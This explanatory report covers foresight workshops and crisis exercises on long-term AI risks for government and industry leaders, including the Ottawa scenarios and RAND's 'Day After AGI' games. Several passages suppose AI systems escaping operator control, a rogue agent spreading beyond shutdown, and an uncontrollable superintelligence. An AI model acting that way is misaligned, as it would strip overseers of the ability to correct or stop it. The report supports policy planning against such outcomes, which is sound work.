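# Foresight engagements on long-term AI risks for senior decision-makers

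## What is a foresight engagement, and which decisions is it meant to change?

A foresight engagement is a structured session in which decision-makers work through several possible futures to make better choices now. The sessions described here concern advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and their participants are ministers, senior officials, company executives and leaders of civil society groups. Some last two hours and others a full day. A facilitator usually presents an imagined state of the world, the participants discuss what their institutions would do in it, and the organisers write up what they heard.

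A science minister may have to decide in this year's budget whether to fund a public body that tests AI models independently of the companies that build them. There is a decent case for it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, describes simulated crises in which governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share. A ministry with its own testers would depend less on the developer's goodwill. But good testers are expensive, other departments want the money, and the body's value depends on how AI develops. If progress halts next year, the testers will spend their time on systems that outside researchers already understand well. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, the body may be too small before it has finished hiring. Experts disagree about which is more likely, and the minister has to decide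 before anyone can find out.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen. A scenario is a description of a possible future that people use to test choices, not a prediction. Foresight is the wider practice of thinking through several plausible futures before choosing. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a literature review by Neels, which found that foresight for technology governance still lacks standard frameworks and that practitioners tend to use whatever helps the decision at hand. As a result, two sessions advertised as foresight can have little in common.

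A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters to the minister. Suppose the testing body costs €100 million and would avert €2 billion of damage if AI advances fast, but none if it does not. A minister who relied on a forecast would fund the body if the chance of fast progress exceeded 5% (the cost divided by the damage averted). That rule stops working well when one adviser puts the chance at 2% and another at 40%, both with credible reasons.

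Scenarios let the minister consider a decision under different futures. Officials first assume fast progress and ask what they would wish they had in place, then assume a standstill and ask what they would regret having bought. This may lead them to change the option. For example, a small permanent team with legal authority to expand once agreed warning signs appear does tolerably well in both futures. If it is worth its cost in both, it is a no-regret action, meaning a measure judged worth taking whichever of the considered futures occurs. That judgement is limited to those futures, since nobody has tested the measure against the ones the organisers left out.

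Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who ran a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office, describe scenarios exercises similarly in *AI National Security Scenarios*. They write that participants temporarily set aside the question of what is most likely and ask of all the futures they consider, including some that look extreme today, "What if they occurred?"

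A minister eventually has to weigh the possible futures against each other, and an official who gives five scenarios an equal hearing has already given them equal weight, perhaps without noticing. The organisers wrote the session's opening scenario, so officials who find it gripping have learned nothing about how likely it is.

### The risks, and the disagreement over timing

Five long-term risks recur in this field, and the Ottawa workshop covered all of them:

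- Loss of control: AI systems act against the intentions of their operators, who cannot stop them.
- Catastrophic misuse: criminals, terrorists or other hostile actors use AI to mount cyberattacks or to design biological weapons.
- Conflict between AI powers: states that compete over AI drift or rush into war.
- Concentration of power: one company, faction or country uses AI that it does control to dominate everyone else.
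- Gradual displacement: people hand over one decision after another to AI systems until humans have little real say.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota add a sixth danger, that a country adopts AI too slowly and declines economically and militarily. A minister who takes the whole list seriously therefore cannot treat delay as the safe default.

"Long-term" describes how long the consequences would last. The events themselves may happen soon or never. Much of the dispute over whether and when they will happen concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI also differ, so two experts who give different dates for it may be predicting different things. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on crisis exercises from the US research organisation RAND, notes that some definitions require human-level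 performance on every intellectual task, while others stress how quickly a system could pass beyond human level.

In a 2026 report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five trajectories for AI to 2030. In a stall, AI in 2030 is barely more capable than it is now. In a plateau, it advances significantly and then slows in some key areas. On the fast path, systems in 2030 are much more capable than today's. On the accelerating path, they match or exceed human level on most or all cognitive abilities, possibly because AI has taken over part of AI research. On the exponential path, many such systems work in parallel and produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human ability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider the stall unlikely and include it to mark the low end of the range. They say that even if capabilities froze at their 2026 level, businesses and governments would keep transforming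 themselves for years as they adopted existing systems. They also warn that artificial general intelligence and ASI could be as little as one or two years away.

Other analysts do not pick a point in that range. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises national security leaders, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, to be ready to adapt strategic plans to events that could arrive this decade, possibly within the current presidential term. Both publications describe what could happen without giving a probability. The minister therefore cannot apply the 5% rule to either, which is a large part of why organisers in this field use scenarios.

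### Three formats

Most engagements take one of three forms. In a scenario workshop, participants compare several futures and consider which policies would work across them. In a crisis exercise, or tabletop exercise, participants take official roles and respond to an unfolding emergency. In a strategy game, rival teams choose actions over several turns while a facilitator decides the results. Defence analysts often call the last two "wargames". The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) defines wargames broadly, as interactive events in which human players act inside a scenario under a set of rules, and includes simulations of natural disasters and economic cooperation.

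### Who controls which decisions

A session can only change a decision that somebody connected with it has the power to make. The table sets out the main ones.

| Audience | Decision | The question in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Crisis thresholds | What evidence that an AI system has escaped its operators' control would bring ministers together within hours? |
| | Testing capacity | Should the state employ people who can examine models independently? |
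| | Emergency powers | Who may order a data centre or a network offline, and under which law? |
| | Treaties | Which limits on AI would the country accept if its rivals accepted them too? |
| Companies | Release | Is a new model safe enough to offer to customers, and with which functions switched off? |
| | Pauses | What test result would make the company stop training or withdraw a product? |
| | Security | How much should the company spend to keep thieves away from its models? |
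| Civil society | Funding | Which research, watchdogs or training should a foundation support? |
| | Campaigns | Which law or company practice should a group press for, or oppose? |
| | Standards | What should professional bodies and unions demand before their members work with an AI system? |

The participants in a foresight engagement may make the decision it is meant to change, or they may only influence it. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two members of the US Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other organisations. They discussed which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous, and which no-regret actions the government could take. Members of Congress can create a testing body by law and vote for its budget. But the executive branch would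 judge, hour by hour, whether a threshold had been crossed, so a session with legislators affects that judgement only indirectly.

The boldest decision for governments on the Ottawa workshop's list is to prevent anyone, anywhere, from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. More modest items include limiting AI in key military decisions and choosing where to restrict automation, such as in nuclear launch. A science minister does not have sole authority over any of these decisions. Several need US and Chinese agreement, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that other governments could meanwhile prepare agreements for the leading AI powers to join later.

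Companies and civil society can do more about AI risks than the usual focus on ministers suggests. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on a literature review, interviews and five RAND exercises to identify what can be done without new law. It proposes that developers of the most advanced models, cloud providers and high-risk users of AI keep a separate AI risk function, give staff a formal route for raising alarms, and document the argument that each system is safe. For smaller firms that only use AI, it suggests a more basic set of measures: a named executive in charge, an inventory of AI uses, a rough sorting of those uses by risk, and a way for a human to override the system where the consequences are serious. Large purchasers, investors and insurers can write safety conditions into contracts. Philanthropies, unions and community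 organisations can help people through job losses and provide credible information about what AI can and cannot do.

Some decisions require more than one organization. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted the power to shut down robots, vehicles and water systems that an attacker had taken over, but noted that the government could do this only together with the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run those systems. A session on that question needs people from both the government and the companies, or at least a plan for reaching whichever side is missing.

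### From a session to a lower risk

Organisers hope, in the end, to reduce risk. Between the session and that result lie several steps, each of which can fail:

1. A leader attends.
2. The leader judges the problem differently afterwards.
3. The leader's institution takes the matter up, for instance by asking staff for options.
4. A decision comes out differently from how it would have come out otherwise.
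5. The changed decision alters the risk.

The minister attends an exercise in September and comes away less confident that companies would warn her in time. She asks her officials for a costed proposal and puts the testing body into the budget. Two years later, the testers find a dangerous capability that the developer had missed.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Three ways games can break sustainability deadlocks* (2022) presents a shorter version of this chain, from an article by Claude Garcia and colleagues on games in environmental policy. In their version, the session must happen, it must change the participants' mental models (their working picture of how the system behaves), and they must then act on what they learned, with each step enabling the next. Garcia and colleagues conclude that powerful people have to play. "Students will not change laws, and interns will not change corporate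 strategies," they write. This is an argument, not a trial result, and it probably understates the influence of staff, since ministers often choose among options that officials drafted. RAND invited mid-level civil servants to its exercises as well as former deputy secretaries. Still, the third link in the list above does require someone in the room who can put the matter on an institution's agenda.

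The third and fourth links deserve the most suspicion. Dougherty recalls in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that national security practitioners held several prominent pandemic exercises before COVID-19, some of which anticipated both the course of events and the policy obstacles eerily well. Yet he says they neither spurred preparation nor guided the response. His article is an opinion piece, not an audit of what health ministries did, but the example shows that an exercise can fail even when its scenario is accurate.

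Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last four links holds half the time when the previous one has held. Then one session in sixteen changes the risk. That might still justify a few hours of a minister's time, but success at an early link tells us little about the last one. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations. That figure is impressive, but it is evidence only of attendance. After-action reports, the organisers' written accounts of what participants discussed and recommended, provide a little more evidence because they show what people said during the session. Testing the fourth link requires a comparison with the counterfactual, meaning what would have been decided without the engagement, and no transcript of the session can show that. At the fifth link, an engagement can increase the risk if a leader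 draws the wrong lesson and acts on it with conviction.

### From "raise awareness" to a target decision

A target decision is the specific choice, with an owner and a date, that organisers want the engagement to influence. Many organisers describe their aim as raising leaders' awareness of AI risk, which is easier to achieve because almost anyone who sits through a session on runaway AI will be more aware of it afterwards.

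To turn the goal of raising awareness into a decision to target, an organiser can ask what an aware leader would do that an unaware one would not, who has the authority to do it, and when that person next has to choose. For a science minister, the target might be: "By 30 November, the minister decides whether the budget request will include a full testing body, a small team that can expand when agreed warning signs appear, or neither." This wording specifies the choice without favouring an option. An organiser who writes a preferred answer into the target is lobbying. That is legitimate, but participants ought to know whether they are attending a lobbying event or a foresight exercise.

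The date matters because sessions lose value as people settle on their positions. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, advises decision-makers in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* that games are most powerful early, while the nature of the problem is still unclear. She says that games played once people are fairly sure of their approach come too late to change the decision. This advice is somewhat at odds with the demand for a sharp target, since the earlier the session, the harder it is to say which decision it bears on. A realistic target for an early session may be a smaller decision, such as whether the minister asks for a costed proposal at all. Bartels also tells sponsors to be clear about the kind of question they are asking, because broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific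 hypotheses.

Some published recommendations come close to this form. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a report be produced, ideally within six months, and presented at a dedicated event to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. This recommendation includes a deadline and a recipient, but to specify a target decision, it would also need to state what the heads of government must choose between once they have the report.

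### What a game is for

Once the target is clear, the organiser has to decide what the session should contribute to it. Bartels also developed a widely used classification of policy games by purpose. Each of its four purposes would give the minister something different.

A system exploration game shows how the parts of a problem fit together. Players might trace who would first learn that a new model was dangerous, and whom that person would call. In a game about alternative conditions, the organisers change one feature of the setting and compare the choices that follow, for example by running the same crisis with and without a testing body. In an innovation game, players invent new options. An evaluation game tests an existing plan against a standard, such as whether the testers could finish their work before a planned release date.

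A fifth purpose is teaching, and many sessions for leaders serve it even when they are billed as something else. Bartels, writing about military education, describes "mini-games" of ten or fifteen minutes that drive home a single concept, as well as longer role-plays in which participants learn mostly from one another. She warns that role-players can come away with wrong lessons that the experience has deeply reinforced, so instructors need time afterwards to correct them. She is also sceptical that one game can produce innovation. The famous cases, such as the US Naval War College's games between the world wars, took many runs over many years and a standing staff to analyse them. A two-hour session with a minister can teach and can expose a gap in a plan, but it is unlikely to produce a new policy.

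### Planning for crises, and the risk of neglecting prevention

RAND has made the fullest case for using such sessions to prepare for emergencies. Smith and colleagues argue that because AGI's effects could be very large but their form is very uncertain, the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance. Policy will more probably evolve through crises and specific incidents that force a response, a point they credit to a 2025 working paper by their co-author Joel Predd. Officials can prepare for crises without knowing which one will come, so the useful work now is contingency planning. This involves finding out which judgements leaders would struggle with, which capabilities they would lack, and which playbooks (response plans, written before a crisis, that say who does what) they would want.

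RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says that the tools and plans needed in a crisis must exist long before the crisis arrives. RAND's 2025 article on assuming the worst adds that ideas that look infeasible today may look self-evident in hindsight. A plan prepared in advance is most useful in the days after a shock, when leaders are suddenly willing to act but have little time to think.

The weakest step is the prediction that governments mostly react. It is plausible but not certain, and a government that believes it may help make it true by delaying rules it could have passed. The practical advice holds even if the prediction is only half right. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted a capacity to analyse AI models quickly, either inside government or through a partnership with AI companies. They also named some steps as worth taking whoever was behind the attack, such as stronger cyberdefences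 around critical infrastructure. The capacity to analyse models is close to the science minister's testing body, which would be useful before a crisis as well as during one.

Critics can object that crisis planning crowds out prevention, since ministers have little time and ministries have limited budgets. A crisis exercise starts after the harm has begun, so players discuss attribution, shutdowns and public messages instead of the earlier decisions that might have averted the harm. Leaders who have a playbook may also feel safe enough to tolerate more risk. The RAND exercises lend the objection some support. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI agent had spread as widely as the scenario supposed. If they were right, even the best playbook would help little. To learn whether crowding out happens in practice, researchers would have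 to compare what officials worked on after such exercises with what similar officials who had not attended worked on. The format seems to matter, since the Ottawa workshop, which compared futures and did not simulate an emergency, led to a report that recommends outright prevention.

Organisers can reply that an exercise need not end with the emergency. It can also use backcasting, which means starting from a future outcome and working back to the steps that would produce or prevent it. That is true, but Smith and colleagues asked only some of their groups to consider what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the events, or to soften them if they were inevitable. In two of the RAND runs that used backcasting, participants discussed building shutdown switches into networked products, which raises worries about security and civil rights. A shutdown switch limits what an escaped agent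 can do, but it does not stop a company from building or releasing the agent. To get the group to discuss how to prevent that, a facilitator has to take them back to the weeks before the release, when somebody with access to the model and the skill to test it might have noticed what it could do.

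## How does a scenario workshop work?

In a scenario workshop, the organisers make many of the choices that shape the answer before anyone enters the room.

The Ottawa workshop of 26 March 2025 shows the steps in detail. Its hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended for the day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

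### The question and the uncertainties

Organisers start by choosing a focal question, which every later step should help to answer, and a year in which to set the scenarios. In Ottawa the question was what the next generation of AI would mean for national security, and the year was 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they could have picked 2027 or 2035 instead, and that this would have changed only the relative likelihood of the possible levels of AI capability.

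Their question is very broad, which suits a government that does not yet know which decisions it will face. The science minister with a budget to settle would get more from a narrower question, such as "What must the state be able to find out about AI models by 2030 without the developers' help?"

The next step is to choose the key uncertainties, the factors that matter a great deal to the answer and that nobody can predict well. The Ottawa organisers used three. The first was capability gain, which could follow any of the five trajectories described earlier, from a stall to exponential growth. The second was controllability, which was either high or low depending on whether users can reliably make AI systems do what they intend. The third was who leads development: many companies with similar systems, two close rivals, or a single developer with an unassailable lead. Combining these options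 gives 30 possible futures (5 × 2 × 3).

Besides their three variables, Cass-Beggs and da Mota list many others that they left out or settled by assumption, including how fast businesses adopt AI, whether thieves can steal models, and whether a war or a pandemic breaks out. When organisers leave a variable out, participants make their own assumptions about it, and two people at the same table may assume different things.

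### From thirty futures to five

Nobody can discuss thirty futures in a day. The Ottawa organisers kept these:

- AI stall: systems in 2030 are only slightly more capable than in 2026, but they are much more reliable and nearly everyone uses them.
- Precarious precipice: AI beats people at a growing share of computer work but falls short of AGI, and experts disagree about whether a sudden leap is coming.
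- Hypercompetition: two or more rival companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- Hyperpower: one company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- Rogue superintelligence: one or more such systems exist and nobody can control them.

In deciding which futures to cut, Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme ones because these are harder to handle and officials usually neglect them. They merged the plateau with the fast path, since people living through a plateau could not be sure it would last. They left out futures that stop at AGI because they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence almost at once. They think humans are very unlikely to control a superintelligence built in the next few years, but they kept two futures in which humans do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on that control.

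The least convincing cut is the removal of futures in which AI is moderately capable and poorly controlled. The organisers argued that less capable AI looks easier to control, and that controllable systems spread further and so create more opportunities for misuse. But they also write that companies and governments may knowingly adopt uncontrollable systems for fear that their competitors will. The precipice scenario includes some of this risk, but no scenario focuses on it.

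The choice of scenarios probably affects which policies a workshop discusses. *Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026 by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, describes four futures. In "Algorithms in the shadows", institutions have rushed to deploy unreliable AI, and the people it harms cannot find anyone responsible. The other three are "AI everywhere all at once", "Wired for connection" and "Automation's ripples and riptides". The report illustrates its futures with scenes from daily life around 2035, such as a tenant whom landlords' software keeps rejecting because her brother babysits at night, but offers no specific policy guidance. Officials who spent a day on the tenant's case would probably discuss rights of appeal, while officials given a scenario about a rogue superintelligence would discuss shutting down data centres.

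Organisers can also involve a larger group in choosing the futures. The first set behind the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) came from an exercise with more than 70 experts. It used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. The team compared the outcomes in pairs and removed inconsistent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A vote makes the selection less dependent on two authors' judgement. It does not make the selected futures more likely, because the experts were not voting on likelihood, which the Government Office for Science declines to estimate.

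Its updated scenarios of June 2026 leave out any intervention by the UK government, so a department can more easily test its own policy by adding it to each scenario and asking what changes. If a scenario already includes the government's response, participants cannot easily tell what that response contributed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, has gathered expert opinion over a much longer period. An early survey for its Expert Group on AI Futures covered 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions (OECD, *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary*, 2024). By its fifth meeting, the group had also described desirable and undesirable futures and used scenario exercises to look for ways to reach the good ones and avoid the bad ones (OECD, 2024). The group's ideas informed the OECD's *Assessing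 potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024).

Members of the group later commented on a set of scenarios drafted by OECD staff. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They drew on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to rule out any of the four, and they assign no probabilities. The scenarios describe what AI can do in nine areas, from language to robotics, but don't specify who owns it or whether anyone controls it, so a workshop on national security would have to add both.

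Scenario names can mislead anyone who moves between these sets. In the slowdown scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, AI in 2030 handles well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. In Ottawa's precipice scenario, AI completes coding and engineering tasks of about the same length, but as the result of rapid, steady progress. The Government Office for Science cites measurements from the research organisation METR that put leading models at 12-hour software tasks, with about a 50% success rate, in February 2026. By that measure, part of a future imagined for 2030 had nearly arrived four years early. A minister who takes "slowdown" to mean the chatbots of a few years ago will therefore plan for AI that is much less capable than the scenario describes.

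### The background paper and the breakout groups

Participants in Ottawa received a background paper before the workshop. In the version that CIGI later published, each scenario has a list of assumptions, its economic and security implications, some suggested policy responses and a short story set in 2030. Such a paper reduces the time spent arguing over definitions. Participants also learn from it what the organisers think, and if they read the suggested responses beforehand, their own recommendations may partly repeat them.

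Background figures can also sway readers. In notes on the trends behind its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) reports that each year the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. CFG multiplies these to get a 12- to 15-fold "effective capability gain" per year, but this figure measures what goes into a model. A model with twelve times the effective computing power is not twelve times as capable in any sense a minister would recognise. CFG warns that the link between inputs and performance is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, but someone who skims the notes may remember only the number.

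At the workshop, participants split into breakout groups, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada facilitated two of them. The published summary covers seven discussions because the organisers divided hypercompetition into corporate and state versions, and hyperpower into American and Chinese versions. Five of the seven therefore dealt with superintelligence.

A group's main job is to trace implications, step by step, from the assumptions to something its members are responsible for. Participants who discussed the stall concluded that adoption would transform national security even if the technology stopped advancing. They reasoned that AI would replace workers, that job losses would lead to unrest, and that cheap AI tools would make angry individuals more dangerous. An intelligence official can act on this reasoning, for instance by asking who currently watches for unrest caused by job losses.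 Participants who discussed the precipice worried that after deep automation nobody would remember how to do critical work by hand.

The two hyperpower discussions show how much participants' existing assumptions shape their responses. When the United States controlled the only superintelligence, participants debated whether it might solve most of the world's problems. They named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would strike before the gap grew too wide. When China controlled it, some called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. Several people explained the difference by calling the United States an ally with similar values. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some could only suggest hoping to stay on good terms with the United States. A facilitator could have used that moment to examine the assumption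 that the United States will remain a like-minded ally, since much of Canadian security policy rests on it.

Participants who discussed the rogue superintelligence expected events to move faster than decision-makers could respond. They considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses and acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. They preferred to prevent the scenario through international agreements, with emergency plans and research on control as further safeguards.

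In the closing session, participants called for international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed measurements that would trigger a response. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers, a government office for AI, and critical-infrastructure status for some AI labs so that the state could share security information with them. One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled superintelligence.

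### Whose conclusions are they?

The three parts of CIGI's report on the workshop carry different weight as evidence. An appendix summarises the discussion. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted the long middle part, which covers the uncertainties and the scenarios, from their background paper. They also revised it after the workshop, since it cites work that appeared months later. The executive summary combines the discussion with background literature. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily reflect all their views.

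The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for the security risks of future AI, including the possibility that a company or state builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. Beyond the measures described earlier, the executive summary recommends:

- restricting the development or spread of AI that could greatly help attackers to cause catastrophic harm;
- promoting reliable and controllable AI tools, while helping people whose jobs they threaten;
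- negotiating arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers;
- building checks so that no chief executive, political faction or country can seize the most powerful systems for itself.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota present these as recommendations that participants raised, along with the worldwide ban on AGI described earlier. The appendix only partly supports attributing the ban to participants. It records calls for international agreements to avoid a rogue superintelligence and for licences to develop and deploy AI, but no proposal for the ban itself.

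The main recommendation has a similar weakness. Participants did agree that governments should prepare for a full range of scenarios. The organisers had chosen the range, however, and had put superintelligence into three of the five futures. The workshop is decent evidence that about 30 informed people found these futures worth a day's work and could draw practical consequences from them. It is not independent evidence that superintelligence could arrive by 2030. (What the Canadian government did afterwards is a separate question.)

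### Testing policies across the futures

The last step is to assess how each policy that came up would do in every scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort theirs into two lists. Their eleven "no regrets" actions, which need to help in most scenarios but not all, include better monitoring of AI incidents, stronger cyberdefences, and archives that would survive a shutdown of the internet. Their "necessary bets" matter most in one particular scenario. An example is the ability to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence until there is enough evidence that humans can control it.

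The usual advice is to carry out the no-regret actions and prepare the bets for use if they are needed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue for starting on both as soon as possible, since capabilities may jump and leave no time. They call the cost of acting now relatively modest but do not estimate it. A government can prepare for both the stall and the precipice, but it cannot fully carry out the bets for both because some of them conflict. For the stall, Cass-Beggs and da Mota would remove regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption. For the precipice, they would have countries agree on limits to the overall level of automation, if necessary.

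CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes a more systematic search. Its five futures are a plateau, dominance by a few big companies, a US-Chinese arms race, international diplomacy and a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. Evaluators rated more than forty policy options for Europe on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the futures. They also recorded how confident they were in each option and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides to it in particular futures.

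One policy that holds up across the scenarios is for governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay, which would help the science minister's testing body. Another is a unified European capital market. CFG rates it critical if big companies dominate or an arms race breaks out, and valuable but less urgent if progress plateaus. CFG also rates it very hard to implement, with little political support, so a policy can be useful in every scenario and still not be adopted.

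The search has two limitations. First, the long list drew largely on CFG's own earlier research, so it was unlikely to include options that CFG's researchers had not thought of. Second, CFG says the twenty measures work as a system in which missing parts undermine the whole. If so, a measure that looks robust on the scorecard may do much worse when a government adopts it alone.

### A worked example

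Scoring the options makes it easier to see how much the comparison depends on which futures are chosen. Suppose the science minister compares three options in three futures, and her officials score each option from 0 to 10 in each future. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | Stall | Precipice | Uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote adoption | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Independent testing | 6 | 7 | 4 |
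| Power to halt development | 3 | 5 | 8 |

An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score available in that future. In a stall, the best score is 8, so testing has a regret of 2. On the precipice, testing is the best option, so its regret is 0. With uncontrollable AI, the best score is again 8 and testing has a regret of 4, which is its largest across the three futures. The largest regret is 8 for promoting adoption and 5 for the power to halt. A minister who wants to keep her largest regret as small as possible therefore chooses testing.

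Now suppose the organisers had left out one of the futures.

| Futures considered | Promote adoption | Independent testing | Power to halt | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 | 4 | 5 | Testing |
| Without uncontrollable AI | 1 | 2 | 5 | Adoption |
| Without the stall | 8 | 4 | 2 | Power to halt |

Every option scores best under some selection of futures, even though the officials' scores stay the same. An organiser who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the futures, without arguing for the policy. An honest organiser can also skew the result by accident, for example by dropping the stall scenario because it seems dull.

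The regret rule does not use probabilities. If the minister is willing to estimate them, she can work out how likely the third future, uncontrollable AI, must be to change her choice. Suppose it has probability *p*, and the stall and the precipice share the rest equally. On average, adoption then scores 7(1 − *p*), testing 6.5(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, and the power to halt 4(1 − *p*) + 8*p*. Adoption scores best if *p* is below about 11%, testing between 11% and 38%, and the power to halt above that. Two officials who put the chance at 15% and 35% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose testing.

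### Should the set include extreme futures?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, the stakes would make it irresponsible for governments not to plan for it. Like RAND, they expect a shock to make once-unthinkable policies acceptable, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. CFG says of its takeoff scenario that a government cannot build the capacity to act once AI is improving itself. Preparation may also help in milder futures. A participant in Ottawa compared it to wheelchair ramps, which turned out to also help people with prams and deliveries.

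The 5% argument relies on a forecast, and its strength depends on how bad the bad outcome is. With the scores above, adoption would still score higher than testing if the chance of uncontrollable AI were 5%. But 0 out of 10 is a mild score for a future in which humanity might die out. If officials gave adoption −100 there and kept the other scores the same, testing would score higher once the chance exceeded about 0.5%, rather than 11%. People who favour including extreme futures will say that this is the correct result. Sceptics will say that the answer now depends entirely on one made-up number, and that anyone can win an argument this way by imagining something terrible enough. The sceptics are right about the arithmetic, but leaving the future out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is also made up and is harder to defend.

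A better objection is that officials may be unable to do anything useful in the extreme future. Several Ottawa participants doubted that planning would help against a rogue superintelligence, since people might not be able to imagine the threat. If every option scored 0 in that future, no option would cause any regret, and adoption would win just as it does when the organisers leave that future out. An extreme future is worth including only if the options perform differently in it, however frightening it is. For a rogue superintelligence, the options that make a difference are mostly measures that work before the system exists, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota also consider prevention far safer than trying to contain one afterwards.

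Extreme futures also take up time. In Ottawa they filled most of the discussions, and none was devoted to the poorly controlled but unexceptional AI that an official might meet next year. Experiments could test whether gripping scenarios also distort people's sense of what is likely. An organiser can reduce both problems by pairing each extreme future with a duller one and showing participants how the ranking changes when either is left out. The minister would then see that her choice between adoption and testing depends on whether she puts the chance of uncontrollable AI above or below 11%, and on whether she believes the score of 4 that her officials gave testing in that future.

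## How does a crisis exercise for senior officials work?

In a crisis exercise, officials are given one possible future and incomplete information, and have perhaps two hours to decide what a president or prime minister should do. This is narrower and faster than a scenario workshop, where they have a day to compare several futures.

### Two hours, two turns

RAND calls its version a "Day After AGI" exercise. Ten to 16 people take part, and none of them has to prepare. Some groups draw on their own experience and speak as themselves, while others play members of the US National Security Council. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the players formed the council's Principals Committee, a cabinet-level group that advises the president. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. A session goes like this:

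1. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and answers their questions.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, which options it has, and what each might lead to.
3. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players get another briefing and hold another discussion.
4. The facilitator asks them to judge their first-turn choices in hindsight.

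The role-play is light. Someone playing the treasury secretary, for example, speaks for the treasury's interests but can depart from them, and need not imitate any real treasury secretary. The players' fictional staffs also give them possible courses of action. This saves time, but it carries the same risk as the suggested responses in the Ottawa background paper, because people tend to choose from the options they are given instead of coming up with their own.

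RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead. Players assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today, except where the briefing changes them. This keeps the discussion on existing agencies, laws and equipment, and stops players from avoiding a problem by assuming that someone will have fixed it. This near-term setting also limits which risks they can rehearse. Gradual displacement fits the format badly because it doesn't happen on a particular day.

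### A method from the nuclear debate

RAND first used the "Day After" method in the early 1990s, in a study for the US Air Force on how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy. Teams of six to 12 people advised an imaginary president in three steps (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993, *"The Day After..." Study*). On "the day of", the nuclear status quo changed in some critical way. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The teams then went back months or years to "the day before" and considered which policies would make such events less likely or less harmful. At each step they wrote the president a decision memo.

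The researchers had considered other ways to find out how Washington's defence experts would approach the problem. A literature review would have covered only the few who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They rejected a questionnaire partly because they had no way to draw a random sample, so percentages would have looked more precise than they were. They also rejected games between two opposing teams because each game might have developed differently, leaving little to compare. When every group works through the same scenario, differences between groups come from the participants. Millot and colleagues believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington, but they did not claim statistical relevance.

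In the original method, every exercise ended with a decision about prevention, but only some of the AGI groups get that far. An organiser who worries about neglecting prevention could restore the old third step, though this would make the session longer.

In 1995 RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks. Officials and industry representatives worked through a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia. The researchers ran the exercise six times over five months, revising the scenario as they went. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that the exercises showed the United States might not know when an attack was under way or who was behind it. Participants broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it in a crisis. Thirty years later, players in RAND's Robot Insurgency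 scenario struggled with the same two problems.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

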